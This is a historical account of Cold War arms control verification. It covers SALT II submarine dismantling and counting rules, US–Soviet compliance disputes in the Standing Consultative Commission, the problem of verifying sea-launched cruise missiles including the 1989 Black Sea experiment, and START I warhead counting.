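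Their procedures allowed a country to scrap the whole submarine or to remove only the section that held the missiles. On some older nuclear submarines, whose tubes rose into the tower above the deck, workers could instead cut out the tubes with the surrounding hull and weld in plates without hatches. All this had to happen in the open, at yards that built and repaired submarines on specified coasts. Workers had to take out the missiles and launching equipment and leave the tube hatches open throughout. They had to begin no later than the day the replacement submarine started its sea trials and finish within six months. (The Soviet Union fell behind with its dismantling in 1976.)

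The Standing Consultative Commission also set a general standard for dismantling launchers. Satellites had to be able to detect any attempt to restore a dismantled launcher, and restoring it could not take substantially less time than building a new one. A country would then gain little by keeping old submarines as a hidden reserve.

The rest of the submarine could remain in service, so the Soviet navy could reuse the Yankee whose missile section it removed in 1981. The procedures also required a country to remove the missiles but not to destroy them, so it could add them to its uncounted spares. If a submarine sank or was damaged beyond repair, its owner could replace it after notifying the other side, but had to dismantle a damaged one in the same way as any other.

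### The Atlas and Titan I launchers

The United States had abandoned the 177 launchers for its first ICBMs, the Atlas and the Titan I, before any of these procedures existed. According to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum that passed on a Defense Department paper, the government had deactivated all of them and declared them surplus by 1966. Salvage crews had worked on all but five, and the silo lids and doors were welded shut. More than 85% of the launchers were no longer under federal control. Private individuals and firms owned some, and state and local governments leased others.

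Soviet officials complained about these launchers in the Standing Consultative Commission in February 1975. They argued that the Americans had dismantled so little that reactivating the launchers would take much less time than building new ones, contrary to the 1974 standard. The Americans replied that the launchers had gone out of use years before the Interim Agreement, so neither the agreement nor its procedures covered them. According to Connor, the Americans also supplied facts about the sites to show that reactivation would be neither easy nor quick. The Soviet side did not mention the matter at the next session.

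The question still mattered under SALT II, where even mothballed launchers counted and left the total only through agreed procedures. The United States declared 2,283 launchers and bombers in June 1979. Adding the 177 old launchers would have raised the figure to 2,460, which was 60 above the initial ceiling and 210 above the later one. The United States would then have had to give up working weapons or dismantle empty silos, many of which it would first have had to buy back or get permission to enter.

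In the treaty's common understandings, the negotiators stated that the 177 launchers were no longer operational, were partially dismantled and did not count. Because this exception gave the exact number and the names of the missiles, neither side could easily stretch it to cover other retired launchers. The Soviet complaint had some basis in the wording of the 1974 standard, but counting welded, privately owned silos made little military sense.

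### The agreed figures

The two sides also agreed to maintain a common data base, with one figure for each of ten categories of weapon. They were to report changes in these figures at every regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission. They were also to tell each other, at least twice a year, which launchers they had dismantled or were still dismantling.

Although the data base did not list individual submarines or their bases, it was a real concession by the Soviet government. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the Soviets regarded secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. The data base also made disagreements easier to find. If American analysts had counted 966 Soviet submarine launchers and Moscow had declared 950, the two sides would have known at once that they needed to discuss either a submarine or a definition.

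The first figures described the forces as of 1 November 1978, and each government issued new ones at the signing on 18 June 1979. The table shows both sets of Soviet figures, from the American Presidency Project. The totals are sums of the declared categories.

| Soviet weapons | November 1978 | June 1979 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,398 | 1,398 | 0 |
| SLBM launchers | 950 | 950 | 0 |
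| Heavy bombers | 156 | 156 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2,504** | **2,504** | **0** |
| MIRVed ICBM launchers | 576 | 608 | +32 |
| MIRVed SLBM launchers | 128 | 144 | +16 |
| **Total MIRVed launchers** | **704** | **752** | **+48** |

In less than eight months, the Soviet Union gained 48 MIRVed launchers while its overall total stayed the same. It probably converted 32 existing silos on land. The other sixteen launchers were at sea, enough for one submarine. A new submarine may have begun its trials while sixteen older tubes left the count, or an existing one may have returned to sea after conversion. The first explanation is more likely, since the Soviet Union was building submarines for the RSM-50 and had already reached the Interim Agreement's limit of 950 launchers.

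The total of 2,504 was 104 above the treaty's first ceiling of 2,400. If SALT II had entered into force then, the Soviet Union would have had to begin removing 104 weapons the same day, with three months to finish for bombers, four for ICBM launchers and six for submarine launchers. It would have had to remove another 150 during 1981 to reach 2,250, making 254 in all.

### Making room for a Typhoon

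Suppose that the Soviet Union had reached 2,250 and that a new Typhoon then left harbour for its trials. Its twenty tubes would have raised the total to 2,270, so Moscow would have had to give up twenty others, in any mix of silos, submarine tubes and bombers. The Interim Agreement was stricter and allowed a country to exchange only its oldest ICBM launchers or other submarine launchers for new submarine launchers. In 1981 the Soviet navy gave up twenty tubes from older submarines, which satisfied both sets of rules.

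The Typhoon's missile was MIRVed, so its tubes also counted toward the lower ceilings, but the Soviet Union had plenty of room under them. One Typhoon's twenty launchers would have brought its June 1979 total of MIRVed launchers to 772, out of a permitted 1,200. Even with the full 820 MIRVed launchers allowed on land, it could have added 236 at sea, enough for eleven Typhoons and one sixteen-tube submarine.

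The Soviet side had proposed a tighter limit on new submarines in the 1975 draft. Its article would have allowed each country no more than 240 launchers on submarines of a new type, enough for twelve Typhoons or ten of the new American Trident submarines, which had 24 tubes each. The final treaty contained no such limit.

The limit of 1,200 MIRVed launchers constrained the United States while its forces were still well below the overall limit. By 1985, six Trident submarines had raised the American count of MIRVed launchers from 1,046 to 1,190. A seventh, the *Alaska*, was due to begin trials that September and would have raised the count to 1,214. The navy made room by retiring the sixteen MIRVed launchers on the *Sam Rayburn*, which brought the count, including the *Alaska*, down to 1,198.

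## What were the two sides forbidden to hide, and how were disputes handled?

SALT II's counting rules would have been useless if either country could lawfully blind the other's satellites or cover what they needed to photograph. Article XV addressed both problems in three short paragraphs. The two governments had accepted almost the same rules in 1972, in the Interim Agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on missile defences, so by 1979 they had been arguing for years about what the rules meant.

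### The rules in Article XV

In the treaty text that the American Presidency Project reproduces, each side promised to use its national technical means in line with generally recognised principles of international law, which presumably ruled out spy flights through the other's airspace. Each side also promised not to interfere with monitoring that met this condition. For example, neither could disable the other's reconnaissance satellites, although both could still develop weapons capable of doing so.

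Interference was sometimes hard to recognise. In October and November 1975, an American early-warning satellite detected several events in the Soviet Union that might have been lasers directed at it. Analysts concluded that the events were large fires at broken gas pipelines, according to the Defense Department paper that Connor passed on. The United States never raised the matter with Moscow.

The third paragraph of SALT II's Article XV prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded verification by national technical means. A complaint therefore had to show that the other side was hiding something on purpose and that this made some provision of the treaty harder to check. A navy could lawfully hide a submarine's new sonar because the treaty did not limit sonar. The ban explicitly covered missile tests, during which neither side could disguise which launcher an ICBM belonged to. Each side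 could still test decoys that missiles release to confuse defences.

Article XV did not require either country to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so the Soviet navy could keep building submarines inside the halls at Severodvinsk. But the exemption covered existing practices, and it was less clear what a shipyard could add later. When a roof went up outside hall 3 in 1980, an American official could have objected that it was a new practice, and a Soviet official could have answered that it was ordinary protection against Arctic weather.

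### Encrypted test signals

Missile telemetry was harder to regulate because both sides had a legitimate use for it. The engineers testing a missile need the data to learn how the test went, and may want to encrypt it so that only they can read it. But the other side needed some of the same data to check the treaty. Under SALT II, an ICBM generally counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from those of existing types. The treaty also capped the throw-weight of submarine missiles. Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. Unlike length, it can't be seen in a photograph.

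The negotiators compromised by allowing each side to encrypt telemetry except where doing so impeded verification of the treaty. They did not list the measurements that had to remain readable. Graybeal defended this vagueness before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, arguing that a precise list would have told the Soviets which signals the Americans relied on and might have encouraged them to design around it. General wording also left the United States freer to challenge later Soviet conduct.

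The vagueness made complaining risky, as Graybeal partly acknowledged. To complain effectively, the United States would have had to explain which measurements it was missing, and so reveal what its listening posts could normally pick up. He expected these discussions to be among the most sensitive and dangerous that SALT II would require.

Encryption had mattered less under the Interim Agreement, which limited launchers but not throw-weight. In 1979 the State Department judged that Soviet encoding had not impeded verification of that agreement. Under SALT II, encryption affected what the United States could learn about the missiles inside submarine launchers, but still did not affect the launcher count.

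### Why the ban on shelters covered only silos

SALT II banned any shelter over an ICBM silo that impeded verification, but it had no matching rule for submarines. The difference came from a dispute about American silos. Crews working on Minuteman missiles had used weather shelters of 300 or 700 square feet since 1962. From 1973 they used prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet, each of which stayed over a silo for ten days to four weeks. Soviet officials objected that these hid the work from their satellites. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet complaint about American compliance.

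The United States replied that the shelters were there to protect the work, for example while concrete cured, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press account from the time, reported that the Soviets then dropped the matter. But according to the State Department's July 1979 compliance report, printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the Soviets said that the smaller shelters still obstructed their view. In November 1978 they added that shelters made it harder to distinguish silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the MIRVed Minuteman III. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, a month before Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty.

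The Americans had a similar complaint about a large net that covered a silo at a Soviet test range in 1977. The Soviets denied that the Interim Agreement applied to the net, but took it down. Both governments therefore had reason to want a firm rule for silos. They probably left submarines out because a rule for them would have disrupted work in both countries' shipyards and was less necessary. A crew could convert a silo under cover and leave it looking much as before, but a submarine had to come out into the open before it could go to sea.

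### The Standing Consultative Commission

Disputes went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments established in December 1972. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and an executive secretary, and sent whatever advisers it wanted. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, usually alternating between the Soviet mission and an annex of the American one, and the commissioners took turns presiding. Either commissioner could call an extra session or send the other a message between sessions.

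The commission had no neutral chairman and no power to rule that a country had broken an agreement. If its members could not agree, they could leave a question open or pass it to the treaty negotiators. A government that was still dissatisfied could raise the matter with the other side's leaders. SALT II also allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

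American intelligence analysts first compared their evidence with the text of the agreements. A working group from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff then decided whether there was a real question of compliance. The President made the final decision on whether to raise it with Moscow. Graybeal thought officials should raise a concern as soon as they had established the facts, since delay let suspicion grow and might tempt the Soviets to test American resolve.

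The commission spent most of its time on practical matters such as dismantling procedures. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal as American commissioner, told the Senate committee that the remaining time was split about evenly between American and Soviet conduct, because the Soviets insisted on balance. If the Americans raised too many questions, the Soviets would find some of their own. Graybeal thought the Soviets had complained about the old Atlas and Titan I launchers partly to balance the American complaints.

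By July 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about the 1972 agreements. The table summarises the State Department's account of them, with some dates from Connor.

| American question | First raised | Result | Connection with submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New silos that might hold ICBMs | 1973 | Washington accepted that they were launch-control posts | None |
| Growing concealment of weapons programmes | Early 1975 | Washington found that it was no longer growing | Covers over hull sections |
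| Size of the SS-19, a new ICBM | Early 1975 | Both sides moved it to the SALT II talks | None |
| Air defence radar apparently tracking ballistic missiles | February 1975 | The activity stopped | None |
| Inaccurate report on dismantled ABM test launchers | After July 1974 | Washington asked for more care in future | None |
| New ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | December 1975 | Both sides recognised Kamchatka as an ABM test range | None |
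| Late dismantling of 41 ICBM launchers | Early 1976 | Moscow admitted the delay | New submarines were replacing the launchers |
| Net over a silo at a test range | 1977 | Moscow removed it | None |

The six Soviet questions were about the Minuteman shelters, the Atlas and Titan I launchers, a radar in Alaska, other American radars, an unfinished missile defence site in Montana, and leaks to the press; none was about American submarines.

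The dispute over the air defence radar shows that the commission could end an activity without establishing its purpose. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans detected signals suggesting that the radar of the SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. This might have been an early step towards turning the SA-5 into a missile defence, which the ABM Treaty prohibited, or ordinary test measurement, which the treaty allowed. The Soviets denied any forbidden testing, but the signals stopped soon after the Americans raised the subject, and both sides declared the matter settled.

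The commission met in private, which Buchheim believed made this kind of settlement easier. Soviet officials would tolerate even the word "cheating" in a closed meeting, he said, but resented it in public. They protested in 1975 about press leaks, and again in 1978 when the US government published a paper on compliance. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that secrecy had a drawback, since the public would more readily believe a specific charge that nobody answered than a general assurance that all was well.

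### Covers in the shipyards

In early 1975 the Americans called a special session of the commission, where they complained that Soviet concealment was spreading. One example was the covering of hull sections for missile submarines. The others were concealment at missile test ranges, apparently connected with a new mobile ICBM, and a cover at an ABM test range.

The Soviet delegation denied that concealment was increasing, saying that Soviet submarine yards were working as they had before and that American submarine yards also made extensive use of covers. This was a strong answer, because the Interim Agreement had the same exemption for current practices as SALT II. The Americans were concerned that growing concealment might later stop them from checking the agreement, but they had not claimed that the covers already did.

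By April, American analysts had concluded that some of the earlier practices had stopped. Washington closed the discussion but said it would keep watching. Connor does not say whether the covers over hull sections were among the practices that stopped, but covers continued to appear at Severodvinsk, including the one over a Delta III in 1980, which only delayed the American count.

### Twenty-three launchers instead of six

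That autumn, a Soviet declaration corrected the American count. At each session of the commission, Moscow reported how far its submarine launchers exceeded the baseline of 740, and therefore how many older ones it had to retire. American intelligence expected Moscow to report an excess of six, but it reported 23.

The difference of 17 was about one submarine's worth of launchers. Raymond McCrory, who headed the CIA's SALT support staff, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that analysts had warned that one more submarine might already have begun its trials. The analysts later checked the Soviet figure and found it correct. McCrory said the Soviets had already started dismantling 34 older launchers, so they had not broken the agreement.

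The Americans might well have found the missing submarine in later photographs. Still, the episode is good evidence that their running total could be one submarine too low for a time, even though they were watching the right shipyards. It is also evidence that Soviet declarations were honest, since this one listed more launchers than the Americans had expected.

### Forty-one late launchers

The Soviets had four months from the start of a new submarine's sea trials to finish dismantling the old ICBM launchers it replaced. By early 1976 Moscow had 51 launchers to dismantle under this rule, and it became clear that 41 of them would miss the deadline. The Soviets admitted the delay before the Americans raised it and blamed technical problems. Howard Stoertz, the national intelligence officer for strategic affairs, told the committee that the admission must have been difficult and would have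 needed approval at the highest level.

Moscow promised to finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin their trials before then. This remedy was practical because each new submarine that went to sea would have added to the backlog, and the United States could check by satellite whether one had left harbour. The State Department reported that the Soviets met both conditions.

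In September 1979 the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson disputed this. He wrote that American intelligence had found that the launchers were not scrapped until October 1976, by which time several dozen more were due to be scrapped. *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (Knoche, 1976) describes a memorandum from late that October, which reports that the Soviets were still dismantling older launchers. The memorandum does not settle whether Anderson was right, since each new submarine required further dismantling.

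The two accounts may differ partly over what counted as finished. The procedures had many steps, and a crew could make a silo unusable long before removing all the equipment. The State Department acknowledged minor discrepancies at some sites after June 1976 but maintained that none of the launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly. Graybeal called the missed deadline a clear violation of the commission's procedures, and the only one he knew of. McCrory said there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed.

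### Sixty-four submarines

In 1978 critics of the SALT agreements accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the submarine limit. Aviation Week's *Soviet Submarines Violate Pact* reported that the Soviets had 64 missile submarines at sea and three more Deltas ready to sail. The Interim Agreement, which both governments were still honouring, allowed 62. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) repeated the charge and added six or seven older Hotel-class submarines. The limit applied only to modern submarines, so it was doubtful whether the Hotels counted toward it.

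The Carter administration answered that the extra submarines had not begun their sea trials, so they did not count. Under the commission's definition, a submarine could be afloat and fully fitted out without having begun its trials. But this answer would have been wrong if the two submarines had really been at sea under their own power. The disagreement was therefore about both the facts and the rule.

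The Heritage Foundation also relied on a 1972 statement by Defense Secretary Melvin Laird that building more than 62 modern submarines would violate the intent of the agreement. The Soviets had never accepted this interpretation. The Americans had made a similar mistake over the SS-19, when they declared on their own that any ICBM much larger than the existing light ones would count as heavy. Moscow refused to agree, then deployed a missile about 50 percent larger. Graybeal concluded that only agreed wording would restrain the Soviets.

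The administration's answer on submarines was probably correct. In the data that accompanied SALT II, the two governments agreed that the Soviet Union had 950 submarine launchers on 1 November 1978, the most the Interim Agreement allowed. American negotiators would hardly have accepted that figure if their own analysts had counted two extra submarines in service. But the critics had come across a real weakness in the sea-trials rule, which did not count finished submarines still at the quay.

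### Reagan's public charges

The commission became less important after Reagan took office in 1981. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that Reagan's administration played down the commission's role throughout his first term, while accusations in the press made useful discussion in it harder. Congress asked instead for regular reports on Soviet violations. An interagency committee in Washington wrote these reports, according to Carlucci's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, so they gave the American government's own conclusions.

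The February 1985 report (Reagan Library, 1985) repeated findings from a year earlier that the Soviet Union had violated two SALT II provisions, one on encrypted telemetry and one on ICBM modernisation. The main issue under the second was a new mobile missile, the SS-25. The administration regarded it as a forbidden second new type of ICBM, while Moscow described it as a modernised version of an older missile, the SS-13. Encryption made this disagreement harder to settle because throw-weight was one of the measurements that separated a new type from an old one. The administration also judged that the Soviets had probably deployed the SS-16, an ICBM that SALT II prohibited.

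SALT II had never entered into force, so Washington had to phrase these accusations carefully. In a letter to British prime minister Margaret Thatcher that October, Reagan (1985) accused the Soviet Union of violating its "legal obligation or political commitment". Soviet public replies focused on American motives. In June, the official news agency, Tass, had accused Washington of gradually "crawling" out of SALT II (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*). In December, when Reagan was about to send Congress nine more accusations, Tass dismissed them as an "anti-Soviet song and dance" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*).

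The main accusation about submarines in these years concerned SALT II's limit on the weight and payload of their missiles. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations* (1985) listed a new Soviet submarine missile, the SS-NX-23, as a prohibited heavy missile. Gertz (1986) reported that the secret version of the administration's December report also alleged a violation involving a submarine missile's throw-weight. His sources said that the missile was the SS-NX-23, and that the public version left out the allegation because sensitive equipment had been used to detect the violation.

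Outsiders therefore could not assess the evidence. Graybeal had testified in 1979 that, as far as he knew, the need to protect intelligence sources had never stopped the United States from raising a question in the commission's private meetings. But if Gertz's sources were right, secrecy kept this accusation out of a public report, where Moscow might have had to answer it.

A second accusation was that the Soviet Union had too many launchers and bombers. In 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* stated that it had at least 250 more than the ceiling of 2,250. That matches the excess of 254 that Moscow had openly declared in June 1979, so the figure was not evidence of a large hidden force. The critics were objecting that the Soviets had not made reductions that the unratified treaty never bound them to make.

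The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance* also covers a subject indirectly connected with submarines, which is Soviet use of the remaining facilities at former SS-7 sites. The SS-7 was one of the old ICBMs whose launchers the Soviets had given up to make room for new submarines. The agency treated the use of these sites as a question under the Interim Agreement, separate from encryption and the Backfire bomber.

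### Poseidon submarines and the 131st bomber

The United States continued to retire submarines while accusing the Soviets of violations. In June 1985 Reagan decided to keep to the SALT II limits for the time being, so the navy retired the *Sam Rayburn*, a Poseidon submarine, to make room for the seventh Trident.

In May 1986, Reagan changed the policy and announced that the SALT limits would no longer bind American forces. He recalled in a directive published by the State Department that he had concluded that month that Moscow had made no real progress in correcting its violations. When the eighth Trident submarine began its trials, he still had two more Poseidon submarines retired, citing the cost of keeping them in service. The navy gained 24 launchers and gave up 32, which lowered the American total of MIRVed launchers from 1,198 to 1,190.

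At that level, the combined limit of 1,320 left the United States room for exactly 130 bombers with long-range cruise missiles. It exceeded the limit by one in November, when it added the 131st. Reagan had announced the decision in advance and the bomber landed in public view, so the Soviets did not need satellites to find out.

### Cheating that nobody saw

All these disputes began with something that one side had observed or the other had declared, so they cannot show how much either side hid successfully. Everard quotes Amrom Katz, an American specialist in aerial reconnaissance, on this point: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden."

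The cases show how closely each government watched the other. American analysts noticed a net over one silo and unfinished work at sites that could no longer launch anything. A state that notices details this small would probably notice a second submarine fleet, although the missing submarine of 1975 shows that a single new submarine could go uncounted for a while.

Graybeal also doubted that the Soviets had much reason to cheat. He argued that they would not sign an agreement they had to break to reach their military goals, and that secret programmes brought delays, extra expense and less reliable weapons. They also could not know exactly what American intelligence was able to detect. This plausibly explains the lack of evidence of secret submarines. But SALT II left the Soviet navy plenty of room to modernise lawfully, so Soviet conduct is weak evidence of how a country would behave under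 a limit that denied it something it badly wanted.

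## Why were cruise missiles at sea and warheads inside missiles harder to count?

American analysts could count Soviet missile submarines by watching shipyards, but this did not help them count cruise missiles at sea or warheads inside missiles. A cruise missile small enough for a torpedo tube could be built in an ordinary-looking factory and carried on almost any warship, and a warhead was hidden in the nose of its missile. The two governments never agreed on a way to verify limits on cruise missiles at sea. They eventually counted warheads by letting each other's inspectors look at them.

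### A ban that was due to end in 1981

A cruise missile is a pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead. The protocol to SALT II barred both countries from deploying cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres on ships, submarines or land launchers, but it was due to expire at the end of 1981. While it was in force, it allowed them to develop such missiles and test them with single warheads.

Neither side would have given up much under the ban. The United States first deployed its nuclear land-attack missile, the Tomahawk, in 1983, and the Soviet Union followed with the SS-N-21 in 1987. These dates are from *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress.

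A cruise missile's range was hard to limit because nobody could determine it from a photograph. SALT II defined range as the distance a missile could fly in its standard design mode before it ran out of fuel. Test flights were not much better evidence, because a country could fly a missile for less than its full range, send it around a racetrack course over a remote site, or wait until no satellite was overhead.

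A missile's range could also change while its outward shape stayed the same. A Tomahawk could fly about 2,500 to 3,000 kilometres with a nuclear warhead, but a missile of the same size carrying 1,000 pounds of conventional explosive reached about 1,300 kilometres. The navy planned a smaller conventional warhead that would leave room for enough extra fuel to increase that range by about half.

A 600-kilometre limit would also have affected the two navies differently. The Soviet navy had built its cruise missiles at sea to attack ships, so nearly all of them had shorter ranges and the limit would not have applied to them. Many could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

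### Many ships and no bottleneck

By 1991 the US Navy planned to equip 99 surface ships and about 90 attack submarines to fire Tomahawks. Sailors could use an ordinary crane to load the missiles from a pier, a floating dock or a supply ship, and loading one into a submarine looked much like loading a torpedo.

OTA concluded that cruise missiles were hard to count mainly because they had no "choke point", a place that every missile had to pass through. Larger missiles had one. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. Workers had to join the SS-20's rocket stages at a plant, so American inspectors could watch that plant's gates. A cruise missile factory looked like other light industry, and the missiles travelled in ordinary trucks. Only a few sites fitted nuclear warheads to cruise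 missiles, but a government willing to accept weaker security and safety could do that work elsewhere.

The INF Treaty banned land-based cruise missiles, which were just as small as those at sea. It was easier to verify because it banned both conventional and nuclear versions, along with their launchers, so any such missile was a violation. The US Navy refused to give up its conventional Tomahawks, which it used in the Gulf War of 1991. A treaty that allowed conventional Tomahawks would also have allowed the factories, engines and test flights that a secret nuclear programme needed.

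Counting launchers, as SALT II did for ballistic missiles, did not work well either. Satellites could have counted the launch hatches on a destroyer's deck, but the same launchers also held anti-aircraft missiles, and submarines fired Tomahawks through torpedo tubes. A launcher limit low enough to restrict nuclear cruise missiles would also have taken away a ship's defences, and a higher limit would have restricted very little.

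### Tags, seals and surprise visits

OTA examined how a complete ban on nuclear cruise missiles at sea might work. Each navy would take its missiles to a special building on shore, where inspectors would check that they were conventional and attach a tag that nobody could copy. A seal over the warhead section would reveal any tampering. Inspectors would then read the tags aboard ships or during loading, and any missile without one would violate the ban.

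This equipment was not ready. The only fully developed tag was a paint containing reflective particles, which dried in a pattern too irregular to reproduce, and seals for cruise missile canisters were still at an early stage. Even perfect tags would have covered only the missiles a country brought in for checking. The country could have hidden other missiles before the treaty began, or built more elsewhere, and loaded them in a crisis.

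Inspectors could ask to visit a suspected hiding place, but getting there would take at least several hours, and their hosts might delay them with a faulty aircraft or truck. OTA thought such a visit had little chance of uncovering an illegal store. It concluded that no arrangement could detect secret stockpiles or small numbers of illegal missiles at sea. Inspections could still make cheating riskier and more expensive by driving it out of declared factories and bases.

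The US Navy opposed inspections of its ships because it did not want foreign officers to study its quieting equipment or damage control. Inspections would also have conflicted with its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons, which it held partly because some foreign ports would have turned away ships carrying them.

In *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles*, Myers (1989), a navy lieutenant, argued that the available technology was good enough for adequate verification, which means detecting violations large enough to matter, but not every hidden missile. Myers advised the navy to defend its cruise missiles as militarily useful and to stop calling limits on them unverifiable.

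Myers and OTA disagreed less than they seem to, because small violations did not necessarily matter. They mattered to analysts who feared that a few dozen hidden cruise missiles could destroy American command centres in a surprise attack. But a cruise missile launched from 500 miles away would take about an hour to arrive, while a submarine's ballistic missile could arrive within 15 minutes. Anyone who thought such an attack implausible could accept far looser monitoring.

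### The Black Sea experiment

On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested seven detectors to see whether they could find a nuclear warhead on a ship. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, arranged the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet navy provided the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta, with one nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launch tube on deck.

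All nuclear warheads contain radioactive uranium or plutonium. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that measures these energies precisely can identify the material. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) recalls that the Soviets limited the Americans to ten minutes of recording, with a KGB officer standing over them. By adding periods for "setup" and "calibration", the Americans collected about 24 minutes of data above the warhead.

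The table shows the radiation they recorded, as reported by Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*.

| Position of the detector | Distance from the warhead | Gamma rays per second |
|---|---|---|
| On the loaded launch tube | 0.7 m | 393 |
| On the empty tube beside it | 2.9 m | 36 |
| On the deck | 27 m | 11 |
| Further along the deck | 32 m | 11 |

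The readings on the deck were almost entirely natural background. On the loaded tube, the detector picked up gamma rays from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which can sustain a nuclear explosion. Fetter and colleagues calculated that the detector would probably have identified both materials in ten minutes from four metres above the warhead. From the side, where the tube blocked more radiation, it could have identified uranium-235 only within about 1.5 metres.

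A Soviet team had more success at a distance by looking for neutrons from the plutonium. Two helicopters with large neutron detectors flew past the *Slava*, and the scientists divided the readings into ten zones along the ship. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, report that at about 30 metres the reading for the zone with the warhead was 6.9 neutrons per second above background, well above the detection threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it was 2.9, just above the threshold of 2.7. On the closer flight, a zone without a warhead also just reached its threshold, and the team marked it "maybe".

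The Soviet navy had used this system to spy on American warships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979. Two other Soviet instruments failed to find the warhead on the *Slava*. One was on a passing ship and could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel. The other was on shore, too far away to detect the warhead.

The experiment was easier than a real inspection would have been. Everyone knew where the warhead was, and Fetter and von Hippel (1990) point out in *The Black Sea Experiment* that the launcher was unshielded and exposed above the deck. A layer of tungsten inside the tube would have hidden the warhead from the American detector, although inspectors might have noticed the tungsten. The scientists from both countries agreed that warheads that were shielded or close to a ship's nuclear reactor would be extremely difficult to find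 with these methods.

Fetter and colleagues concluded that the measurements revealed no detailed information about the warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories later disagreed. According to Cochran, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory compared the data with a library of American designs and worked out the general type of warhead. Cochran thought the result harmless, but a government that lets a rival record a full spectrum cannot be sure how much the rival will learn from it.

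### Promises without verification

In December 1987 the US government agreed to hold joint experiments on verifying cruise missiles at sea. Cochran complained in 1989 that it had done nothing to keep this promise and had opposed the Black Sea experiment. The government probably had concerns besides verification. The United States was ahead in these missiles and, as Fetter and von Hippel noted, felt no urgency about limiting them. Soviet officials argued that without such limits, a treaty on other long-range weapons could become meaningless.

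By September 1989 the dispute over cruise missiles at sea was holding up the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), so negotiators dealt with them outside the treaty. In June 1990 the two governments agreed that each would declare every year how many nuclear cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres it planned to deploy at sea. The declarations were "politically binding", not legally binding, and neither side could declare more than 880 missiles. The United States planned to deploy fewer than that, so the ceiling changed little, but the agreement did require the Soviet Union to disclose its plans.

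A much larger change came in 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow made American officials worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove all its tactical nuclear weapons, including nuclear Tomahawks, from ships and attack submarines. Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar promise on 5 October. According to Cochran, both sides withdrew the weapons over about two years, without a treaty or joint inspections.

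Washington had opposed limits on these missiles for years, arguing that compliance could not be verified, but then accepted an unverified promise to withdraw them. OTA inferred that Bush did not think secret missiles mattered much, since each side still had thousands of other long-range warheads. It warned that secret missiles would matter more if those other forces became much smaller. The promises also let both countries keep the missiles in storage and redeploy them later.

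### START I and warheads counted by type

Ballistic missiles posed a different problem because the two governments could count the launch tubes but now wanted to limit the warheads too. START I, signed in July 1991, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles.

According to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, the two sides agreed on a number of "attributed" warheads for each existing type of missile, and they counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that many. They generally counted a new type as carrying the highest number of warheads tested on it. This extended SALT II's type rule, which had settled only whether a missile counted as having several warheads.

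Some missiles carried fewer warheads than they could hold, so the two sides allowed limited discounts on the number counted. The Soviet RSM-50 submarine missile, which had flown with seven warheads, counted as having three. To claim a discount on its land-based Minuteman III, the United States had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one, which made it harder to restore the original number of warheads. A country could not use two numbers for the same type of submarine missile at bases on the same ocean, so an inspector at a given base knew which number applied.

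START I also counted a submarine's tubes earlier, from the day it first entered the water instead of from its sea trials, and assumed from that day that each tube contained a missile. Under this rule the third Typhoon would have counted in December 1983, four months before American satellites confirmed that it existed. START I could use the earlier date because it required the owner to report its forces in detail and admit inspectors, so the other side no longer depended on satellites seeing the shipyard in clear weather.

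For the first time, inspectors could also count the warheads on submarine missiles. They chose a missile at a base, and the country that owned it opened the front end, keeping the warheads under a shroud that hid their shape and surface but not their number. The inspectors then checked that the missile held no more warheads than the number attributed to its type.

### New START and the warheads on each missile

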